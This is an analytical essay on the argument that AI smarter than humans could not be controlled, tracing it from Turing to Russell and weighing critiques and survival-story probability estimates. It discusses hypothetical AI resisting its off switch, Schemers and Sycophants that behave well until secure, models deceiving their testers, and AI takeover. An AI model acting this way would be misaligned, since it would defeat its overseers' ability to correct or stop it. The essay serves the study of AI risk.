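# The argument that AI smarter than humans could not be controlled, and the two ways of denying it

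## The argument and where it came from

The argument from uncontrollable superintelligence is that artificial intelligence (AI) will become far smarter than people, that people cannot control what is far smarter than they are, and that AI is therefore a grave danger. Versions of it go back to the first years of electronic computing, and by late 2026 its best-known living advocate was presenting it to heads of government.

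The argument has two premises. The superintelligence premise is that people will build AI smarter than humans, though the argument needs only that they realistically may. The uncontrollability premise is that if people build such AI, they will be unable to control it. Some people reject the argument because they think AI of that kind will not come. Others grant that it may come but think people could keep it under control. These two replies rest on different evidence, and a person can hold either without the other.

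People can follow this argument without knowing any computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made it on American television, as Amar Ujala's *AI Could Be More Intelligent Than Humans in Three Years* (2026, in Hindi) reported. He said that people rule the earth because of their brains, not their muscles, so they will lose control when AI has a much better brain. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old's supervision of a very tough adult. The comparison does not depend on how AI works, when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it would mean harm.

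Even someone who gives each of the two premises only even odds arrives at a one in four chance of a superintelligence that nobody can control. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called unscientific. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview in which Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. But the comparisons that make the argument easy to grasp leave out the fact that people will build whatever AI there is, whereas five-year-olds did not build the adults around them. The argument also depends heavily on the words "smarter" and "control", neither of which has one obvious meaning.

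### The basic terms

In this report, a superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The definition is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), whose book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

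Hinton uses "superintelligence" more loosely, to mean "smarter than people". He gave that definition in an interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, while mocking President Trump's wish to rename AI in general "superintelligence". A system slightly smarter than most people would fit Hinton's definition, but it would give much less support to the claim that nobody could control it.

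Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever the system would otherwise do. Oversight, one means of control, is checking a system's behavior closely enough to detect and correct what is harmful. Alignment means that the system's own goals accord with what people want or with their interests. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, instead uses the term "AI takeover". According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he defines it as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. A takeover would involve loss of control, but people could also lose control without a takeover, for example if they could no longer stop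 the systems that run a payment network but those systems didn't rule anybody.

Control and good behaviour can each exist without the other. An airline passenger usually gets where she wants to go because the pilot is competent and also wants to land safely, but she does not control the flight. A prison governor controls inmates who would leave if they could. Likewise, a superintelligence might cure diseases and answer politely for ten years, but this would not establish whether anyone could have stopped it had it done something else. Control concerns what people are able to do, so good conduct is at most indirect evidence of it.

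Some writers don't distinguish control from alignment. Bostrom's "control problem" covers both limiting what a superintelligence can do and giving it goals that make the limits unnecessary, so an aligned superintelligence would count as a solution. On the definitions used here, it might be safe, but people would control it only if they could still overrule it.

### From Turing to Russell

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early, very short version of the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing asked his audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible. He thought such machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could become cleverer by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

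Those few lines contain both premises. Most of the talk defends the possibility of a machine that learns, which bears on the superintelligence premise. The machines' immortality and their conversation with each other explain why they would pull ahead of people, but not why the more intelligent side would end up in charge. Turing offered little support for that step beyond a reference to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which a people has destroyed its machines for fear that they would become its masters.

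Turing did not treat that step as certain either. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's remarks from 1951, that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel greatly humbled. So Turing, who made the argument on the radio, also raised one of the oldest replies to it, the off switch. According to the article *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect remote, though not "astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

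Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the assumption that a machine must remain "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy" because people made it. His main reason was speed. Just as a driver may react too slowly to avoid hitting a wall, people may understand what a fast machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter.

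Wiener explained why this defeats control more carefully than most later writers did. To prevent a disaster, a person needs a way to change the machine's course and the information that it is time to do so. Wiener compared lacking that information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. The operator of a fast machine can likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a mountain of unsold bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

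None of this requires a machine more intelligent than its owner. Wiener also concluded from it that if people cannot interfere once a machine is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". A machine that learned strategy from war games with badly chosen rules, he wrote, might win on points at the cost of national survival. This is the problem of alignment, which Wiener derived from a failure of control about twenty-five years before personal computers were common.

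Wiener was less convincing about intelligence itself. He wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and argued that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master, but he gave no actual example. He also pointed to a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and concluded that it had escaped the programmer's completely effective control. But a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the machine off. Wiener did not supply the premise that AI would become smarter than humans, and he partly doubted it, because he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time.

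I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The definition appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good.

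Good's reasoning explains how superintelligence could arise, but it depends on a first ultraintelligent machine, which his definition simply supposes. He guessed that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the money. He also predicted, in a line included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century, but none did.

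Good put what he had to say about control into a proviso. He wrote that after the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without the proviso, his warning reads as a promise. Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote the sentence almost always leave the proviso out, and the version in organism.earth's collection does end just before it.

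The proviso is also odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which helps only if it is already willing to tell them the truth. Good gave no reason to expect the machine to be either docile or rebellious, so his paper leaves open whether it could be controlled. He was hopeful at the time, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. This concerns rival states, and could be true even if a careful builder could control the machines.

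Bostrom argued for both premises at book length. He surveyed several routes to superintelligence and thought AI the most plausible. He turned Good's proviso into his central question, which was what people would have to do before such a system exists to be safe once it does. He answered the hope that a very intelligent machine would also be wise and kind with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He did not argue for a timeline. He said he was not predicting that a breakthrough was close, and he treated superintelligence in this century as only fairly likely. He thought control looked very hard and that people might get only one attempt at it, but he did not claim it was impossible.

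Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, connected the uncontrollability premise to engineering practice in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Building on Wiener's remark about purposes, he argued that engineers give a machine a fixed objective and then make it as good as possible at achieving it. In his view, the objective will be wrong somewhere because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine has a reason to resist the off switch because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. Like Bostrom, he compared humanity's prospects with those of the gorillas and gave no date for the arrival of AI smarter than humans, since he thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still to come.

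Russell's version differs from the plain argument in that his premise concerns only machines that engineers build by the usual method. He proposed another method, in which the machine is uncertain what people want and has to learn it from their behaviour. He argued that such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. His book therefore contains both the most concrete mechanism for loss of control and a case that people could keep control if they changed how they build AI.

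### The argument in 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

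Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, had been making the case for over a decade. *Mocking AI Panic* cites an article in which he, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

The institute's statement is weaker than the three-sentence argument, which helps explain its broad support. People can sign it whether they believe that control is impossible or only that researchers don't yet know how to achieve it. The statement sets a condition that consensus might one day satisfy, so it leaves open the possibility of control. The statement would be harder to justify without the superintelligence premise, since there is little point in prohibiting what nobody could build. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*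 quotes one signatory who denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense and called it a demand for adequate safety measures.

Hinton restated the argument several times in the autumn of 2026. In the October interview he said, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." According to Constantin, Hinton and about 400 other scientists called on the day the interview appeared for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. That request concerns systems that already exist, and a person can support it without believing in superintelligence.

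In November Hinton spoke in Toronto alongside Christiano, who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to Field, Hinton gave two reasons to think that AI smarter than humans could not be controlled. The first was that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want, and a system that gives answers people like may not be pursuing the goals its makers intended. The second was that nature has some examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, but only a few.

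Christiano told the audience that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15 percent, and that his much-repeated comparison with a coin toss applied only if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. These are one expert's subjective estimates, and they depend heavily on what he assumes about policy. Two days after the lectures ended, Hinton discussed AI safety with the European Union's heads of state and government in Dublin, as NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reported.

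Hinton does not treat catastrophe as certain. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he told the *Guardian* he is no "doomer". Amar Ujala reports his view that people can avert the danger through strict government rules and AI systems that have no wish to harm anyone. A superintelligence with no wish to harm people would be well on the way to alignment. Unlike Turing's power switch, Hinton's hope does not depend on people being able to stop it.

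## What the premises prove, and the ways to deny them

The popular form of the argument leaves out a premise that it needs. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People will build superintelligence, or realistically may.
2. If people build superintelligence, they will be unable to control it.
3. So there will be, or realistically may be, a superintelligence that nobody controls.
4. A superintelligence that nobody controls will do grave harm, or realistically may.
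5. So AI is a grave danger.

Line 1, the superintelligence premise, and line 2, the uncontrollability premise, together prove only line 3. Parents cannot control their grown-up children, who are often stronger and sometimes cleverer, but most parents come to no harm because of what their children want. The popular form of the argument leaves out line 4, the harm premise, which is mainly a claim about goals.

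Defenders usually support the harm premise with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom first stated formally in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Chess programs illustrate this on a small scale, since weak and strong ones have the same goal. Bostrom's examples included a superintelligence that cares only about counting grains of sand.

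The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build, so it cannot show that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably do harm. Defenders therefore add instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell's reason for expecting a machine to resist being switched off is an example of instrumental convergence.

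### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that the case is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their version, the first premise combines lines 1 and 2, saying that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Unusually for critics, they think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

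A machine would need intelligence like a person's, but greater, to escape human control. It would have to look beyond its assigned task, notice that people could unplug it and work out what they intend. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of a narrower kind, instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal without ever questioning the goal. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow from them.

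Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, they say, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a machine that exceeds people in every kind of thinking should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A much-improved version might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

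The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argued that it would have to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. Suppose that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always keep the one it has. Häggström allowed for odd exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, the machine would have a reason to change it, because doing so would save paperclips.

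He replied to the Go example by distinguishing between considering a thought and concluding that it is true, which Müller and Cannon had treated as the same. A superintelligence can consider any thought that a person can, but it need not conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better by the standard of winning at Go", a machine that does not believe that keeping promises is better than breaking them is not mistaken.

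Häggström said that this reply assumes no standard of "better" binds every intelligent mind. His reasoning would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and that knowing them moves such a mind to act on them. He called this combination a "tall order" and doubted it. He also admitted some circularity in his argument, since the idea of a machine with a fixed final goal assumes that moral insight would not change that goal. Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom had considered that pleasure might be the only good, in which case a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever yields the most pleasure.

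Häggström is more convincing than Müller and Cannon on whether the argument is valid. A single sense of intelligence, "skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments", works in every step. Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people revise their goals. But a woman who gives up a career for her family is weighing one thing she cares about against another. Her case does not show that a mind that cares nothing for people would come to care about them by thinking harder.

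Müller and Cannon make a narrower point that still holds. The paperclip machine has one fixed goal, separate from the rest of its thinking, and nobody has shown that the systems engineers actually build will have goals of that form. A system that picked up a jumble of half-consistent concerns from human writing might revise them much as people do, for better or worse. This affects how likely the harm premise is, but the argument remains valid. Even if Müller and Cannon's objection succeeded completely, it would give little comfort, because they accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and that people would not control it.

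### Why a person can deny one premise and accept the other

The uncontrollability premise describes what would happen if people built superintelligence, so someone can accept it and still be sure that people will never build it. An astronomer can similarly believe that nobody could stop a large asteroid due to strike next week, and also that no such asteroid is coming. Conversely, someone can expect superintelligence within five years and think that people would keep control of it.

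The uncontrollability premise has to be a claim about what building a superintelligence would lead to, whether or not anybody builds one. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If the premise were read that way, anyone who denied it would be asserting that people will build superintelligence, and nobody could consistently reject both premises, as plenty of people do.

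Someone who denies the superintelligence premise needs reasons to expect AI progress to stall, while someone who denies the uncontrollability premise needs reasons to think that people could stop a system more capable than they are. The two questions still affect each other a little, because people would have more time to work on control if superintelligence arrived after thirty years of slow progress than if it arrived next spring.

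The phrase "denying controllability" has two opposite meanings. It can mean denying that people could control a superintelligence, as defenders of the argument do, or denying the argument's premise about control, as some of its critics do. Those critics accept that superintelligence may come but hold that people could control it.

### A worked example

The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the product of three probabilities:

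risk = P(superintelligence) × P(uncontrollable, if built) × P(harm, if uncontrolled)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The risk is their product, 0.10. Anna thinks the first is far too high and cuts it to 0.05. Ben accepts the first but is much more confident about control, so he cuts the second to 0.04. These made-up figures show how differently the two denials work.

| | Superintelligence | Uncontrollable, if built | Harm, if uncontrolled | Risk today | Risk once superintelligence exists |
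|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Anna | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Today Anna and Ben agree that the risk is one in a hundred. If somebody then builds a superintelligence, the first probability, that one is built, becomes 1 for both of them. Even if they change their minds about nothing else, Anna's estimate of the risk rises twentyfold, to 0.20, while Ben's only doubles, to 0.02. The more a person's low estimate depends on superintelligence never being built, the more it rises if one is built.

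If researchers proved that nobody could control a superintelligence, Ben's risk would jump to 0.25 and Anna's only to 0.025. Ben might also learn that he was wrong about control only when it failed, while Anna could see increasingly capable systems appear and revise her estimate with some time left to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that superintelligence would be disastrous, has criticised this kind of calculation. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* lists three of his complaints. People don't update enough after supposing that an earlier stage has happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, which makes any danger look tiny if the list of stages is long enough; seven stages at even odds come to less than 1 percent. The third problem is mild with only three factors, but the other two remain. For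 example, once Anna supposes that superintelligence exists, she has to imagine a world in which AI advanced much faster than she expected, and 0.4 may then seem too low to her for the second factor.

Others would reject the numbers altogether, an objection stated in the title of the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The objection is fair against anyone who treats 0.10 as a measurement, but it does not affect the comparison between Anna and Ben. That comparison depends on which factor each of them cut, and it would be much the same with other figures.

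### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI. It analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one of those premises to be false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
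- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The two plateaus deny the superintelligence premise, one because people can't build such systems and the other because they choose not to. Oversight denies the uncontrollability premise. Alignment is harder to place, because people may have no power over the system and be safe because of its goals. Strictly speaking, that denies the harm premise, but many people who say superintelligence could be controlled are thinking of alignment. Russell's proposed machine, which is unsure what people want, belongs under both headings.

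The paper's terms do not quite match the argument about superintelligence. "Extremely powerful" there means capable of threatening humanity's survival, and the paper notes that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might qualify if people put them in charge of the economy and of weapons. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would therefore not establish a technical plateau. Its definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not mere loss of political control. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years, which matters a great deal for some of its conclusions.

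Each story calls for a different response. If a technical plateau prevents anyone from building such powerful AI, little needs to be done to stop it, and safety researchers could concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. Alignment calls for technical research, but the paper also suggests a less familiar approach. If powerful AI systems are neither devoted to people nor hostile to them, treating them as partners and giving them rights may make conflict less likely. The paper also sees a case for investing in the space industry, which could reduce competition for resources on Earth.

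A ban on powerful AI is hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, building it brings rewards, and any country or company that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the most plausible ways past these obstacles. In their scenario, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. The city's destruction might have led to a ban, but because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety work should include preparing to turn an accident, or a near miss, into a ban. Their precedents are mixed. Three Mile Island did great damage to nuclear construction in the United States, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no government has banned them.

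Oversight requires the most effort, because it has to keep working. People would need tools to detect dangerous systems and shut them down, and every such tool depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a switch. Small risks also add up over time. A system of oversight with one chance in a thousand of failing disastrously in any year has about a 63 percent chance of doing so within a thousand years. Over fifty years the chance is only about 5 percent, so a good part of the pessimism about oversight comes from the length of the period chosen. Another reason given for pessimism does not depend on the period. If AI systems proved safe, developers would make them more powerful, and the old safeguards might not work on the new systems.

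### What the estimates assume

The paper treats the four stories as layers of protection and computes the chance that every layer fails. It gives several sets of figures to show how much that chance varies.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
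| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four layers the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues do not endorse any one row, but they think the strong optimist is unreasonable, given the difficulties each story faces, and that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80 percent confident that powerful AI will never appear still leaves a 20 percent chance that it will. To get the chance of destruction below 5 percent, that person must also be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work.

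Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance that a layer holds when all the earlier ones have failed. The figures are defined this way, so the calculation does not require the layers to be independent. Such figures are hard to estimate. The figure for oversight should be the chance that it works in a world where powerful AI exists, no ban has held and attempts at alignment have already failed, but it is easy to estimate the chance that oversight works in general instead.

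If four layers each hold half the time, the chance that all of them fail is 6.25 percent when earlier failures make later ones no more likely, and 50 percent when a single cause defeats all four together. The paper describes the challenges to its stories as structurally independent, but it also grants that alignment and oversight share some of them. An AI system in conflict with humanity is both misaligned and harder to supervise. The race between companies and countries that makes a ban difficult also leaves less time for alignment and oversight. So a moderate optimist who reached 6.25 percent by judging each layer separately probably set the figure too low.

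### The replies and the authors' answers

*AI Survival Stories* appeared in June 2025 in the first volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Four replies and an answer from the authors followed in December. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”* (2025) credits the paper with making explicit where people disagree about the risk. The sharpest reply was about the harm premise.

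In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argued that conflict between powerful AI and people does not have to end in destruction. States have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but these facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity. He made a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always want more. The conclusion of the paper he was criticising follows only if a future AI system, with any of a wide range of goals, would do best by seeking power even if that meant destroying humanity. Svarc found no defence of this much stronger claim in that paper.

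He also thought their evidence of failed alignment was weak. One example was a model that, when given a sum to work out, asked the user a needless question before answering. Many of the cases in a much-cited list of failures came from systems unlike today's leading models, and half of them were older than the training method under criticism.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted much of this in their reply to the critics. They said they had never claimed to prove that alignment would fail, and that instrumental convergence needed only to lower its chances by a few percentage points. But they rejected the comparison with states. States deter each other because each can hurt the other, and people may have no means of hurting a superintelligence. They added that an AI system might have more reason to seek power if people kept replacing it with newer models and frustrating its goals, and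 they cited newer experiments in which leading models deceived the people testing them.

Svarc is right that neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence shows that an uncontrolled superintelligence *will* do grave harm. But the point about deterrence is a good reason to think that it *may*, since a weaker party that cannot retaliate depends on the goodwill of the stronger one. The argument needs only this weaker claim. "Grave danger" then means a risk of unknown size, so people who accept the whole argument can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

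Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, pointed to a survival story that the paper had barely covered, in which many superintelligent systems might exist, most of them indifferent to people, and each might keep the others from taking over. He concluded from this omission that anyone who estimates the risk by listing ways to survive will overlook some and put the risk too high, while anyone who lists ways to be destroyed will overlook some and put it too low. He recommended doing both and treating the results as an upper and a lower bound.

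Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle and offered to add Dung's case as a fifth story, though they doubted that they had missed much. They also sketched a simple model that supports it. If there is a single superintelligence with some chance of being aligned, everything depends on that chance. If there are many and they bargain with each other, the aligned ones get a corresponding share of the world's resources, and people can live on that share. Cappelen and colleagues then listed ways this could fail. The systems might fight rather than bargain, hostile ones might find it easy to destroy people, and aligned ones might be weaker because alignment reduces their abilities. In any case, people's safety in Dung's story would depend on a balance among machines that people do not control.

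Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, questioned whether a technical plateau would end the danger. She distinguished sudden disasters from risks that build up gradually, as in a financial crisis, where each bank's decisions look harmless until the whole system is fragile. Ordinary AI systems, spread through the economy, politics and the military, might weaken society in this way even if none of them were very powerful. The authors replied that if relatively weak AI brought about human extinction over centuries, they would not call that a technical plateau. This keeps their classification consistent but makes a plateau much harder to establish, because showing that superintelligence will not come answers the argument from superintelligence without addressing Vredenburgh's worry about weaker systems.

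Her other objections concerned the ban. One was that a regulator who assesses one new model at a time may find each one worth a tiny extra risk, even when the total risk is intolerable. The authors answered that the regulator should also count the fact that each year of development makes AI harder to give up. Vredenburgh also thought that officials who weakened safety rules in the hope of a useful accident would be treating its victims as mere means. The authors replied that they favoured making use of accidents, not causing or allowing them.

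Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred proposed a different trigger, unrest over jobs lost to automation. They knew of no good historical case in which such unrest had permanently stopped an industry from automating, and they noted that discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy.

### A ban, and an uncontrolled AI that does no harm

A ban would make line 1 false, but people who campaign for one usually do so because they accept the rest of the argument. Their position is therefore very different from the view that superintelligence is technically out of reach. Expecting a ban is also an odd reason not to worry, because if enough people stopped worrying for that reason, governments would be under little pressure to impose one.

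The other remaining way to reject the argument is to accept that superintelligence will come and that nobody will control it, but deny that it would do harm. Cappelen and colleagues observe that indifference to humanity would be enough, for example in a system interested only in obscure mathematics or in leaving for space. They object, however, that indifference would not protect people for long. If the first superintelligence left Earth without hurting anybody, the companies that built it would go back to work on another that they could use. Svarc replied that the same companies have a much stronger incentive to avoid building one that wants to destroy people. But that incentive does not guarantee that they know how to avoid it.

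The paper also describes outcomes in which AI takes over and people live on, either in something like a wildlife refuge or, more happily, under an AI world government that otherwise leaves them alone. It counts the second outcome as survival because people would keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Someone who thinks losing self-government is itself a grave harm would disagree, and for that person line 3 is already the catastrophe, whatever the superintelligence wants.

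## The case that greater intelligence defeats human control

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Bostrom opened his book with this comparison, and Russell calls it the "gorilla problem", as a Cato Institute review of *Human Compatible* notes. Many of the people who cleared the gorillas' forests had nothing against gorillas and only wanted farmland or timber. A superintelligence could likewise ruin people's prospects without ill will, by taking what they need and using it for something else.

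The comparison is weaker as an argument about control. Gorillas never controlled people and had no say in how the human brain evolved. Bostrom granted that people, unlike the gorillas, build the machine themselves, but he thought an unfriendly superintelligence would keep them from replacing it. Human power over gorillas also doesn't come from individual intelligence alone, since an unarmed genius with no help would not dominate any gorillas. People gained that power through language, tools and knowledge built up over generations, so the comparison applies only to AI systems that can also share knowledge and act together.

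In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared humans trying to control smarter AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no adult he can trust. The child starts with all the authority, but he has to hire someone to run the company, invest his money and choose his school. He can judge candidates only by an interview or a work trial he devises, without résumés or references. Some candidates are Saints, who want to look after his interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases him in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

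He could ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but he cannot tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. He could choose the adult whose decisions most resemble his own, but a company run the way an eight-year-old would run it will soon fail. He could let each candidate manage things for a while and keep the one with the best results, but a Sycophant will arrange results that please him, and a Schemer will behave well until the job is secure. Cotra argues that developers choose an AI model in much the same way, because they reward outward behaviour and know little about the inner workings that produce it.

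The child's position is hopeless partly because Cotra left out everything that protects real heirs, such as trustees and courts. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that the child might still limit the new manager's authority, or have the candidates criticise one another. Whether people could do anything similar with a superintelligence depends on why such protections work between humans.

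### Where the less clever side keeps control

People often control others who know more than they do. The owner of a private hospital can dismiss a surgeon without knowing any medicine. A large bank understands its own business better than any regulator does, but the state can inspect, fine or close it. Britain's Parliament ended the East India Company's rule in India in 1858, although the company had governed millions of people and kept its own army.

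A hospital owner can pay a second surgeon to review the first one's work, and too many deaths will show up in the records. Bankers who defy a court can go to prison, and they would need thousands of employees to cooperate if they wanted to defy the government. Neither the owner nor the government has to be as clever as the people they oversee. These cases refute the simple claim that the more intelligent side always ends up in charge.

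But the safeguards also depend on conditions that might not hold with a superintelligence. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that nobody could penalise such a system for breaking a contract, because it could keep copies of itself in many places. The second surgeon is useful because he is as skilled as the first and gains nothing by covering up for him. A second superintelligence might have the skill, but people would need some way to know whether it was on their side. The argument also assumes a far larger difference in intelligence than the one between a surgeon and a hospital owner.

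Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that the only model he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". The baby's inability to fire his mother is a good reason to doubt that he controls her. He can get food by crying, but he cannot overrule her about a vaccination. He is safe because she cares about him, so Hinton's example supports alignment but does little to show that people could keep control.

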